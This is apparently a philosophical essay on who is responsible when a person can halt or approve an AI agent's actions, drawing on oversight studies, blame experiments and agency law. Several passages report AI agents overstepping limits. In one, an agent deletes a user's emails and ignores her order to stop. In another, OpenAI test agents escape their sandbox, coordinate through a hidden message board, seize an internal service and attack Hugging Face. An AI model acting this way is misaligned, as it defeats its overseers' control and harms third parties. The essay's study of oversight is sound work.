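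She can do well or badly at letting the agent run. To do it well, she needs to know how the agent is performing overall, and checking a sample of orders is a good way to find out. Suppose something goes wrong and one order in ten is bad. Of the 90 orders she checks in an hour, about nine are bad, and she recognises five or six. That is a poor result if her job is to catch all 40 bad orders, but finding five in an hour gives her an excellent reason to halt the agent. If she doesn't, she is responsible for the bad orders that follow, including those she never sees.

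When faults are rare, though, Dana would have no reason to halt the agent. If one order in a thousand is bad, halting it would block hundreds of good orders to prevent a single mistake. A railway manager could likewise prevent every accident by running no trains. Being able to halt a system therefore doesn't make a person to blame for everything that goes wrong while it runs, but she is to blame if she had, or should have had, good enough grounds to halt it.

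### Whether an earlier ability is enough

Dana's partner might answer that she could have prevented the mug order by choosing a slower pace the week before. A similar point applies to the principle Frankfurt attacked, that a person is responsible for an act only if she could have done otherwise. Storrs-Fox (2025) notes in *Inability, fallibility, and the positive case for PAP* that the principle is implausible if it requires this ability at the very moment of acting. In his example, Laura punches Al. Ten milliseconds before her fist lands, it is too late for her to stop, because a decision to stop would take perhaps 200 milliseconds to reach her arm, a figure he takes from the pedal experiment. She is still responsible for the punch. Similarly, a man who jumps into a pit at 8.55 so that he will be unable to help a friend at nine is still responsible for not helping.

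The usual remedy, which Storrs-Fox credits to Mele, is to ask whether the person could have done otherwise at the time or earlier. But not every earlier ability counts. If a pedestrian runs in front of a car too late for the driver to brake, it doesn't matter that the driver could have taken another road that morning. Storrs-Fox suggests that the principle's defenders can ignore an earlier moment if the person could not reasonably have foreseen then that her actions might lead to the result. He leaves the exact condition to them, since he doubts there are good reasons to accept the principle at all.

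When Dana chose the pace, she could have worked out in a minute that she would read fewer than a quarter of the orders. We can trace the bad orders that went through back to that choice, as we could when she switched off the delay, but that is no reason to say she placed them. Laura meant to throw that very punch and could have held it back, whereas Dana could only have changed the pace, before the agent had chosen anything.

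She also can't excuse herself by saying that because she read the mug order and missed the mistake, she must have been unable to catch it. Storrs-Fox argues that most abilities are fallible, and that a golfer who misses a short putt may still have been able to hole it. Some philosophers disagree, and say that the golfer had only a general ability to hole such putts. But if Storrs-Fox is right, Dana's 60 per cent success rate means that she has the ability to catch mistakes but sometimes fails when she uses it. Whether a particular miss is her fault depends on how carefully she looked.

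An agent's speed is a better excuse for someone who was trying to keep up with it. Storrs-Fox discusses a driver who hits a pedestrian because somebody has secretly drugged her coffee, slowing her reactions. She seems blameless. He then imagines that the drug made her unable to avoid the pedestrian but did not cause the collision, and finds it far less clear that she is excused. Suppose Dana spends the hour chatting to a friend and never opens a notice. The agent was too fast for her to check everything, but that isn't why the mug order went through. If she had worked through the notices as fast as she could and not reached the one for the mugs, the agent's speed would be the reason, and her partner would have to ask who set that speed.

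### Choosing a speed that defeats one's own veto

If Dana set the agent to 400 orders an hour so that nobody could expect her to check them, the speed does not excuse her, because she deliberately caused her own inability to check. But people usually choose a high speed because they want what it produces. The question then is whether the gain justified the loss of control, rather than whether the speed excuses them.

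Sometimes acting too fast for a person to intervene is clearly justified. An airbag has to inflate before the driver could approve or cancel it, and one with a ten-second veto would be useless. Nobody thinks a carmaker did wrong by leaving the driver out, provided the airbag works reliably. Dana would need a comparable reason. If prices change by the second and slow orders often fail, she may have one. If the agent could spread its orders over the day without any disadvantage, she can hardly justify a pace that lets nearly nine in ten bad orders go through.

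An agent's speed can also increase gradually. Dana might raise the limit from 60 orders an hour to 90 in June, 200 in July and 400 in August. Switching off the ten-minute delay would have been a single, obvious decision to give up her veto. Raising the limit leaves the button in place, but each increase beyond 90 reduces the share of orders she has time to check. This makes it easier to believe that she didn't realise what she was giving up. But at 400 she would see about 50 unread notices expire every ten minutes, and after a day of that she could hardly claim not to know.

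The people who check the work often don't set its pace. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer announced the target, hundreds of developers produced more code as they took up the tools, and the reviewers had to deal with the result. A reviewer who approves a change she hasn't read is responsible for that approval, but whoever doubled her workload without adding time or people shares responsibility for what gets through. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes may go through without human review. Somebody can then be asked to defend the decision to let a change through unreviewed.

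A cap on quantities would do the same for Dana, since she sets it once, with time to think, and the software applies it within milliseconds. But a limit set in advance catches only the kinds of fault its author had in mind. Knight had a limit on the prices of its orders, but it did not apply to orders, like the 212, that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. Nine months earlier, another of its trading desks had used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added safeguards against that error but, according to the SEC, did not consider whether its other systems might also send faulty orders.

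## When the person cannot see or understand what there is to stop

If Dana slows the agent to 90 orders an hour, she can spend 40 seconds on every notice and none expires unread. But she still recognises only 60 per cent of the bad orders. If one order in fifty is bad, eighteen bad orders arrive in a ten-hour day, and she lets about seven of them through after reading the notices. A slower pace would not obviously help, because she lacks the knowledge to recognise them.

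The person may not know that the agent has placed an order, what the order amounts to, why the agent placed it, or that she can cancel it. The cancel button works in all four cases, but she has a different degree of control and a different excuse in each.

### An order nobody told her about

Suppose the app sends no notice for orders under £50, and the agent buys the 600 mugs in twenty lots of 30, at £45 a lot. Dana could cancel any lot within ten minutes, but on a page of the app she has no reason to open.

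Dana can cancel the mugs in the sense that the lot would disappear if she pressed "cancel". In the same sense, someone who has forgotten the code for a burglar alarm can switch it off, because they can press every key on the pad. But both would succeed only by luck, so Dana has no veto control over the lots in any sense that would interest her partner. She does keep control over the agent as a whole, because halting it would stop the lots along with everything else.

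Dana's ignorance doesn't remove any authorship that comes from her instructions. She didn't know about the tea towels either, but she still bought them, because the brief covered them. But the ten minutes don't make her any more the author. A capacity theorist who required only a working button would have to say that Dana was buying mugs while she dressed the shop window. Frankfurt also requires that she be prepared to intervene, and in a general way she is, since she would cancel any bad order she heard of. But that readiness couldn't affect the mug order while she didn't know about it.

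She isn't to blame for failing to cancel the lots unless she ought to have known about them. She ought to have known if she had promised her partner that she would read the full list of orders every evening, or if she had set the £50 threshold herself so that her phone would stop buzzing.

### An order she misreads

Now the notice arrives and Dana opens it. It reads "50 × white mug, case of 12". She notices the 50, which is about five weeks' sales, and lets through an order for 600 mugs.

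Dana had veto control over this order. She looked at it, thought about it and could have cancelled it on purpose. But she saw no reason to, so her veto did not serve the purpose her partner had in mind when he agreed to the arrangement. Whether she let the order stand intentionally also depends on how the order is described. She intentionally let an order for mugs stand, but not an order for 600 mugs.

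Di Nucci's knowledge condition covers whatever a person can reasonably be expected to find out, so it again seems to make her purchase intentional, if it was an action of hers at all. The words "case of 12" were on her screen, and anyone would say she should have read them. But her carelessness does not mean she bought 600 mugs intentionally. A man who takes the wrong coat from a restaurant has not taken it intentionally, even if the owner's name is sewn into the collar and he could easily have looked.

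The trouble may lie in the word "expected", which can mean what we predict, as when we expect a train at noon, or what people ought to do, as when we expect guests to wipe their feet. If Di Nucci's condition is about what Dana would in fact have known or found out, she doesn't meet it, because she was skimming. Her purchase is then unintentional, if it is hers at all. If the condition is about what she ought to have found out, it is a good test of whether she is to blame for her mistake but a poor test of what she intended. The example of the man who phones his friend fits the predictive reading better, since what matters there is whom he could expect to reach.

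When an agent must ask for approval before acting, the problem may not appear in its request at all. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile her suppliers' invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the auditor that file. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable. If she says yes, she has sent the file, because her approval is the command that sends it. She has also unintentionally disclosed the invoices.

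Hossain and colleagues tested how often people approve such requests. Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each judged twelve requests, six of which broke the user's instructions, from a simulated agent. One group of twenty saw a short description of the action. Another also saw its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A third saw all of this plus the user's original restriction and a complete log of the agent's earlier steps. The last group saw the same facts as the third, along with a sentence connecting them, such as one explaining that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

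| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence as well may have helped, but after adjustment the data are compatible with anything from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to about 4 more. People who had every relevant fact still approved a quarter to a third of the requests they should have refused. When the breach depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the two best-informed groups each approved 7 of 30 requests.

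These figures give a rough idea of how much a better notice could help Dana, who has 40 seconds for each one. If she erred as often as the volunteers did, a short description would let her catch about eight of the eighteen bad orders in a ten-hour day, and a notice that stated the consequence would let her catch about fourteen. But she would also cancel more good orders, about 125 instead of 74. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad order does compared with cancelling a good one. Half the requests the volunteers saw were bad, but only one in fifty of Dana's orders is, and people who seldom find anything wrong may well check less carefully.

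In a separate test without participants, the monitoring software meant to state the consequence detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. A reviewer who relied on it would not be told the consequence of the rest, and would again have to judge those from the request alone.

A person can also read an act correctly and overlook what is wrong with it. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous theoretical draft, describes a hypothetical investor whose trading software has learned from three years of her own transactions. Under market pressure, the software begins to profit at the expense of less-informed traders. She may be able to see the trades, but they resemble the ones she would have made, so nothing prompts her to ask whether she should stop them. The draft predicts that users will let such a system run for some time after it has turned harmful, though no experiment yet supports this.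 If the prediction is correct, software that closely matches its user makes her feel more like the author of its actions but also makes her worse at supervising it. The investor may have an excuse if she had no idea that anyone was losing by the trades. If she knew and it didn't trouble her, most people would blame her for that indifference.

### An order she cannot explain

In the original story, Dana could have read the notice correctly and still had no idea why the agent was ordering 600 mugs from a firm she had never heard of. The firm might have been closing down and selling its stock at a third of the usual price, or the agent might have misread a sales figure.

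Dana has complete veto control here, since she knows what she would be stopping and can stop it. She doesn't need to know the agent's reasons to be the author of the order, just as an investor doesn't need to know why her broker chose the shares he bought for her. But without those reasons, Dana can't tell whether she should cancel the order.

Not understanding what an agent is doing is a poor excuse for letting it continue when stopping is easy to undo. Someone whose agent places a strange order for mugs can cancel it, find out why it was placed, and order again tomorrow, so being unable to explain the order is itself a reason to cancel it. Not understanding is a much better excuse when stopping is dangerous. A pilot whose aircraft suddenly dives may not know whether it is malfunctioning or avoiding a collision, and a wrong guess may kill everyone on board, so we would forgive him for hesitating.

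In *Brain–Computer Interfaces* (2018), Wolkenstein, Jox and Friedrich list three reasons a system can be opaque, drawn from work on the ethics of algorithms. A company may hide how its software works, perhaps to protect it from competitors. The people affected may lack the training to understand it, or the software may be so complex that even experts can't follow it. For Dana, these call for different responses. If the company hid that its agent favours suppliers who pay for preference, her partner should take it up with the company. If she merely can't read the technical record, she could ask someone who can. If nobody can explain the agent's choices, she has to decide whether to let it choose at all.

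Wolkenstein and colleagues think opacity matters less for someone who steers her wheelchair by brain signals than for someone whose bank uses an algorithm to assess her credit, because the wheelchair user experiences the results herself. They add that this changes if the chair hits a passer-by. Dana may reasonably gamble her own money on a system she doesn't understand, but her partner bears half the loss, or all of it in some versions of the story.

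An agent could explain its actions, but Wolkenstein and colleagues warn that an explanation produced afterwards, in terms people can follow, may give false reassurance or only a partial understanding. Dana would probably accept "bulk discount ahead of the Christmas season" whether or not it described what the software had done. Hossain and colleagues review experiments suggesting that explanations can lead people to rely on a system too much unless they also make its conclusions easier to check. One display that helped people find errors in an agent's record faster also made them more confident when they were wrong. That is presumably why Hossain and colleagues linked each stated consequence to the log entries that support it, though their experiment did not test the links separately.

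### A button she does not know she has

Dana's colleague sees the notice about the mugs, understands it and thinks it's a disaster. Nobody has told him that swiping the notice left brings up "cancel", so he goes back to work.

He had the means to stop the order, but he doesn't meet Frankfurt's condition, because nobody can stand ready to use a control they have never heard of. On Clarke's condition for omissions, he is responsible only if he would have been able to cancel had he intended to. That depends on how long he would have needed to find the button, which depends on whether he would have thought to swipe.

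The colleague could have stopped the order but believed he couldn't, whereas John among the sharks wrongly believed he could help. The order went through because the colleague did nothing, but we learn nothing bad about him from that, except perhaps that he gave up early. Someone who cared a great deal would have rung Dana or tapped everything on the screen. We would expect that of him if the notice had concerned heaters known to catch fire.

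People also make the opposite mistake of relying on a veto they don't have. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm with her before acting. She thought this was an approval rule, but it was only a request. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming, and carried on when she told it to stop.

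### When not knowing excuses

A cook who serves nuts to a guest with an allergy is not to blame if the guest never mentioned it. But if the guest wrote it on the booking form and the cook never reads the forms, we do blame him, though he knows just as little when he serves the dish. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance, where an earlier failure, such as not reading the form, leads a person to do something he would otherwise have known to avoid.

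They disagree about what such a person is to blame for. Suppose two cooks both ignore the forms, but only one has a guest with an allergy, who falls ill. The cooks were equally careless. If they are to blame only for the carelessness, they deserve the same amount of blame, and the illness is one cook's bad luck. If the blame extends to serving the dish, the cook whose guest fell ill deserves more. The same puzzle arises if Dana has skimmed past case sizes for months and it mattered only once. The loss seems to give her partner something further to ask her about, because responsibility includes having to answer for a result, without making her more careless than she was the week before.

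If a stricter argument is right, almost everyone who acts in ignorance is excused. A person who acts in ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for the ignorance. She is to blame for the ignorance only if it came from an earlier failure for which she is also to blame. If she didn't realise that failure was wrong, we have to look further back, and she is to blame only if we eventually reach something she did while knowing she shouldn't. Dana would have to have thought, at some point, "I ought to read these properly, and I won't," and most careless people never think that.

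Even if blame must start somewhere, it may not have to start with conscious wrongdoing. Clarke allowed for this when he suggested that a man may be directly responsible for not buying the milk he forgot. Dana was at fault for skimming the notices, even if she didn't think it was wrong, because she could see that her partner's money depended on them, reading one took less than a minute, and she didn't care enough to do it. The strict argument is still useful because, to meet it, her accuser must identify the moment when she could have done better with what she knew then, and can't simply point to the 600 mugs.

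Responsibility often goes back to the moment when someone decided to run a system she can't read. In the spring, Dana chose an agent whose notices give quantities in cases. If she knew that and could have changed the setting, she is responsible for misreading Tuesday's notice, because she chose the agent. If the company switched the display from single items to cases in an unannounced update, the company is to blame, at least for the first such order. After that, Dana knows about the cases, and she is responsible if she makes the same mistake next week.

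Whether a person is careless in deploying an opaque system depends on whether she could foresee that it would make mistakes she wouldn't recognise, whether she could have limited the damage in some other way, and who would be harmed. If she can't tell good orders from bad, she has all the more reason to cap quantities in advance, and it is hard to excuse her for relying on her own inspection if she knew she was bad at it.

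The person who chose the system may not be the one who has to read the notices. If Dana hires a student to watch the phone and tells him nothing about cases, his ignorance excuses him but not her. So an approval prompt doesn't make a reviewer responsible if he can't interpret it. Responsibility stays with whoever gave him the job, provided that person could have known he would be unable to do it.

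### How people use the stops they have

Whether it is reasonable to rely on a person's veto or approval depends partly on how people usually use these powers. Most of the recent evidence concerns agents that write software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93 per cent of the permission requests it shows them. Anthropic sees this as part of a pattern of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The figure alone can't establish that, because a perfectly attentive user would also accept 93 per cent of requests if that share were harmless.

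*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who work with coding agents, cites earlier research on warnings, which found that showing people a request does not ensure that they understand it, and that they pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it enough, would produce the same behaviour.

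Experienced users often stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40 per cent. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns (a turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. In effect, they had replaced an approval rule with a veto rule. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were watching and stepping in when it mattered.

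That may be so, but we can't tell from the interruption rate whether they stopped the right things. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32 per cent, and 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study doesn't count the harmful steps that users watched and let pass, which we would need to compare them with Dana. Claude sorted the reasons, and Anthropic was studying its own product, which is used mostly for software. Part of the shift may also come from a default setting that asks for approval of each action, which people change once they know the product.

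Some of the other results suggest that people oversee agents less where faults are harder to recognise. Among organisations that use Anthropic's models directly, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. But Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A question from the agent can alert someone who doesn't know there is anything to stop, which a stop button can't do. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be asking at the right moments.

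Yan's experiment comes closer to Dana's situation, because its 113 participants had no professional background in software. Each supervised a simulated day in which an agent took eighteen actions, such as buying things and sending messages, and seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

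The people who wrote their own rules blocked less of the overreach than either of the other groups, about 20 percentage points less than those who judged each action and about 14 less than the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent raised it, and then they mostly said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Repetition doesn't explain the result, because this group faced fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 against 18. Yan notes that the three arrangements differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

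It is also unclear whether all 133 approvals were mistakes. If Dana's agent asks whether to buy tea towels she never mentioned, and she says yes, she has extended its authority. Some participants may have liked what the agent proposed, and nobody loses money in a simulation. But the result is still relevant to the claim that a person is in control because the system asks her first. Under an approval rule, her yes makes the act hers even if she gave it no thought. Such a rule can therefore attribute to people many acts that they never wanted and would have forbidden if they had decided in advance.

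### When OpenAI learned that there was something to halt

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security skills broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI ran the tests and could have stopped them on any day. The main sources on what its staff knew, and when, are two documents it published on 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

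In late May, one internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, through which supposedly separate agents were communicating. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced the activity to a security test in which agents were using the message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The leaders handling the incident did not grasp the significance of the message board at that point, and security testing resumed on 7 July.

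The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, dates the start of the attack on Hugging Face to 11 July. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR does not know why so many ended then, so the end of the attack is not evidence that anybody chose to stop it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data were affected. OpenAI's staff investigated only on 19 July, after another alarm, and on 20 July they connected their agents with the break-in, shut the test down and told Hugging Face.

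On 11 July, OpenAI could have halted the agents but didn't know they were attacking anyone. By 17 July it knew about the attack but not that the agents were its own. It was in the same position as Dana with the twenty small lots, and nobody could fairly blame an engineer for not pressing a button on 11 July. The people on call on 27 June were in a different position because they saw the activity, considered whether to stop the test and misjudged it. The team that saw the message board in May knew something that those leaders still didn't understand in July.

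Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. That wording leaves open whether they should have done so at the time, which decides whether OpenAI's ignorance was culpable. An alarm on 27 June looks much more serious to someone who knows what happened on 11 July. By 7 July, however, OpenAI knew that agents in these tests had taken over one of its services, so its decision to resume is harder to excuse than its decision not to stop in June. METR can't settle this question, because OpenAI's investigation and response were outside its remit. METR's account of the agents' behaviour is also limited, because the record ran to over a thousand very long transcripts and the three investigators had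 to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI's earlier decision to run the tests without several of the safeguards that protect its public products also matters. It wanted to measure what the models could do at full strength, and it now says that the guardrails in those products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. That aim is a good reason to switch off safeguards that would have blocked the agents, but a much weaker reason to do without a system that could have alerted someone to what the agents were doing without blocking them.

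## Whom observers and the law hold responsible

Newspaper readers, jurors and prosecutors also have to decide how much the power to stop a machine matters, often soon after an accident and with few facts. If people routinely treat someone who could have stopped a machine as though she had done what it did, the capacity view has some basis in ordinary thinking, and she will bear the consequences even if the view is false. Their judgments can't settle whether it is true.

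### Drivers who should have braked

In the best-known experiments on this question, Awad and Levine (2020) described imaginary crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a primary driver and a secondary driver, whose job was to monitor the first and step in after a mistake. Either driver could be a human or a machine. A machine driving while a human monitors it resembles Tesla's Autopilot, and the reverse arrangement resembles Toyota's Guardian.

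In "bad intervention" crashes, the primary driver correctly kept to the lane and the secondary driver swerved into a pedestrian. In "missed intervention" crashes, the primary driver drove straight towards a pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to swerve away. Participants rated on 100-point scales how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it. After a bad intervention, they mostly blamed the driver who had swerved, whether human or machine.

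Missed interventions are closer to Dana's case. The second study, with 779 participants, also included cars with only one driver. The averages below come from an earlier version of the same work, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018). They combine the ratings of blame and causation because participants answered the two questions similarly.

| Who was in charge of the car | Rating of the human | Rating of the car or its maker |
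|---|---|---|
| Human drives alone | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| Human drives, machine monitors | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Machine drives, human monitors | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Machine drives alone, human is a passenger | 32.6 | 75.6 |

The monitor, who could have intervened, received more than twice the rating of the passenger, who could not. But only the monitor had the job of intervening. Nobody in the study was like Dana's colleague, who had a working brake but no duty to watch the road, so the figures can't show whether people were responding to the power to intervene or the duty to do so.

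Awad and colleagues suggest that people may blame the passenger because they think he accepted some responsibility by getting into the car. However, the maker of an ordinary car received a slightly higher rating, though its car was not at fault. Ratings in the thirties may reflect little more than people's reluctance to rate anyone near zero when a pedestrian has died.

The human who drove alone and the one who only monitored received similar ratings, but in these stories both failed to prevent a death. The lone driver didn't turn towards the pedestrian. He stayed in his lane and failed to swerve, just as the monitor did. Someone who holds the capacity view might cite the ratings as evidence that people treat failing to stop a car as almost the same as driving it into someone, but neither human did the latter. We can therefore learn little from the ratings about the difference between placing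 an order and letting one through.

The car's ratings changed more. A car that drove alone received 75.6, but one that made the same mistake while a human was supposed to be watching received 59.5. The human did not receive more blame in return. In the first study, a human who failed to correct the car received 72.7, and one who failed to correct another human received 74.0.

The size of the effect depends on who answers. When both drivers made a mistake, participants rated the human about 17 points above the machine in the first two studies, which used paid online volunteers. The gap was about 11 points in a fourth study, which presented the crash as a news story, and only 2.6 points when Awad and Levine repeated that study with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. They infer that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers, and that legislators should therefore set the safety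 standards. The representative sample gives only weak support for this, because jurors come from the general public, which blamed the two almost equally. That study also had no fully automated car for comparison, so it can't show whether most Americans go easier on a carmaker when a human was supposed to be watching.

### A nurse who approves, watches or has no say

*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, compares something close to an approval rule with something close to a veto rule. Participants read about an AI system that decides which hospital patients need help first. It wrongly gives one patient low priority, and the patient dies. In the first experiment, with 260 participants, a nurse either had to authorise the system's decisions, could intervene when necessary, or had no control once the system was running.

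Participants held the nurse about equally responsible whether she had to authorise decisions or could only intervene. When she had no control, their ratings differed from those in the other two conditions by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect, presumably because they blamed her much less.

If people were judging authorship, we might expect their ratings to differ between the first two cases, because a nurse who authorises a decision has given a command, while one who merely could have intervened may have done nothing. The similar ratings make more sense if participants thought she had the same duty to check in both cases. But the groups averaged fewer than ninety people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

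A second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it did not, participants blamed the hospital's IT staff and board more, but their view of the nurse, who had to work with the badly designed system, didn't measurably change. The increases in blame were clear but small, accounting for roughly 2 per cent of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board.

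### The moral crumple zone

The nurse's position is close to one that Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure she had little control over. Here the person protects the technology, because people continue to think that it is sound and that she was at fault. This can happen without anyone intending it, so the operator is not simply a scapegoat.

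One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators judged it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Newspapers reported human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that the newspapers wrote little about the designers of the control room or the managers who had put up with faulty filters for weeks.

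Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors, so the autopilot switched off and the pilots had to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane. American news reports still focused on the pilots.

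Elish also describes how the rules for certifying autopilots can produce this result. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot gets that time and still crashes, only he can have failed. The company that sells Dana's agent could use the same reasoning. If it defined a correct order as one that came with a ten-minute chance to cancel, every bad order would be Dana's mistake by definition, even if the agent placed 400 orders an hour.

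When Elish says that people "misattribute" responsibility to operators, she assumes we know how much they deserve. That is harder to decide in her two main cases than in Dana's, because Elish's operators switched off pumps and pulled back a control stick, while Dana only left a veto unused. Two well-known accidents also can't show how often operators get too much blame, and Elish discusses a case in which the manufacturer was blamed instead. In the 1980s, its radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation.

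The experiments support part of her account. People judged a machine less harshly when a human was there to correct it, and the bad design of the nurse's system didn't lead them to excuse her. But they blamed the human in the car no more for failing to correct a machine than for failing to correct another person. At least in that study, some of the blame taken off the machine didn't fall on anyone.

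### Authorship, duty or visibility

None of these experiments asked participants whether the monitor or the nurse had *done* what the machine did. They did ask whether the monitor had caused the death, and people who blamed him tended to say yes. But that doesn't show they thought the machine's actions were his. Awad and Levine cite research showing that people are more likely to call an event a cause if it breaks a norm. The monitor broke a norm by not doing his job, so we would expect even people who thought only the machine was driving to rate him highly as a cause.

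Duty explains most of the results, but it is hard to separate from visibility, because the person with the duty to intervene is usually the one nearest to the accident and is easy to picture. An experiment could separate the two by describing a colleague who sits beside the screen but has no duty to watch it, and a supervisor at home who has that duty. If participants blamed the colleague more, they would be responding to who was there rather than to who had the duty.

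Visibility probably matters more outside the laboratory. Participants in an experiment learn in two or three sentences what each party did wrong. But after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, television repeatedly showed a video of the woman in the driver's seat glancing down into her lap. No similar footage showed the engineers who had written the software.

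### The right of control in agency law

Courts have an older set of rules, the law of agency, for deciding when the acts of people such as buyers, brokers and estate agents bind those they act for. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, start from the definition in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. An agency exists when one person, the principal, shows that she wants another to act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the other agrees. According to the Restatement's commentary, the principal must throughout be able to assess the agent's work, give him instructions and end the relationship.

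The power to stop an agent is therefore only part of what the law requires. Dana's bank can block her agent's payments, but the agent doesn't act on the bank's behalf, so the bank isn't its principal. A person who had given up all control wouldn't be a principal either. The power the Restatement describes also differs from Dana's cancel button. Ending the relationship stops an agent from making further purchases, but the contracts he has already made ordinarily remain in place, much as halting Dana's agent doesn't affect its completed orders.

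Whether an act binds the principal depends mostly on the agent's authority. Desai and Riedl give the example of a boss who hands her assistant a document at three in the afternoon, says it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and picks up the phone before he can ask anything. He sends it by a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. He probably had the authority to do so, because someone in his position could reasonably believe that she would accept the most expensive service.

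Suppose Dana had hired a human buyer and given him the same written brief. If he ordered 600 mugs, a court would ask whether he could reasonably have believed that she wanted fifteen months' stock. He might reasonably have believed it if the supplier was closing down and selling cheaply. If she had let several large purchases through without complaint, that would count in his favour too. An unused veto can therefore widen an agent's authority, but only because of what the agent can infer from it. Even if he had no authority, Dana might have to pay if she had led the supplier to think he did.

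Software can't consent to act for anyone or hold a reasonable belief about what its user wants. Desai and Riedl therefore apply agency law to AI agents only by analogy, as a list of problems that engineers should try to prevent. They warn that treating software as a legal person could let its owners escape liability. After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives said, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024, and the customer did not have to show that anyone at the airline could have stopped the message.

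### Accepting an order afterwards

If a human buyer had exceeded his authority on Tuesday, Dana could still ratify his order on Thursday, and she would then be bound as if she had authorized it from the start. She could do this by telling the supplier that she accepted, or by putting the mugs on sale. Staying silent for long enough can also count as ratification, if a reasonable person who didn't want the goods would have objected.

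Dana must know the important facts to ratify an order, so she doesn't ratify one for 600 mugs by accepting boxes that she thinks contain 60. She must also accept or reject the deal as a whole, so she can't keep 60 mugs at the bulk price and send back the rest.

Dana ratifies the order if she knows about it and lets it stand when she could refuse it, whether or not she was able to stop it earlier. She could therefore ratify it on Thursday even if she had no cancel button on Tuesday. If she had a cancel button but never learned of the order, she hasn't ratified it.

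The doctrine may matter little for orders placed by software, because a court that regards the software as Dana's own tool can hold her to the order from the beginning, without asking whether she accepted it later.

### Criminal law and the willed movement

Criminal law normally holds people responsible only if they have acted, and lawyers have traditionally defined an act as a willed bodily movement. Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu (2020) argue in *When Thinking is Doing* that this definition is too narrow for brain-computer interfaces, whose users can act without moving. They want the law to broaden its definition and treat most such acts like any others. They add that users may have limited control over their brain signals and limited ability to foresee the results, which in some cases could affect how we should judge them ethically.

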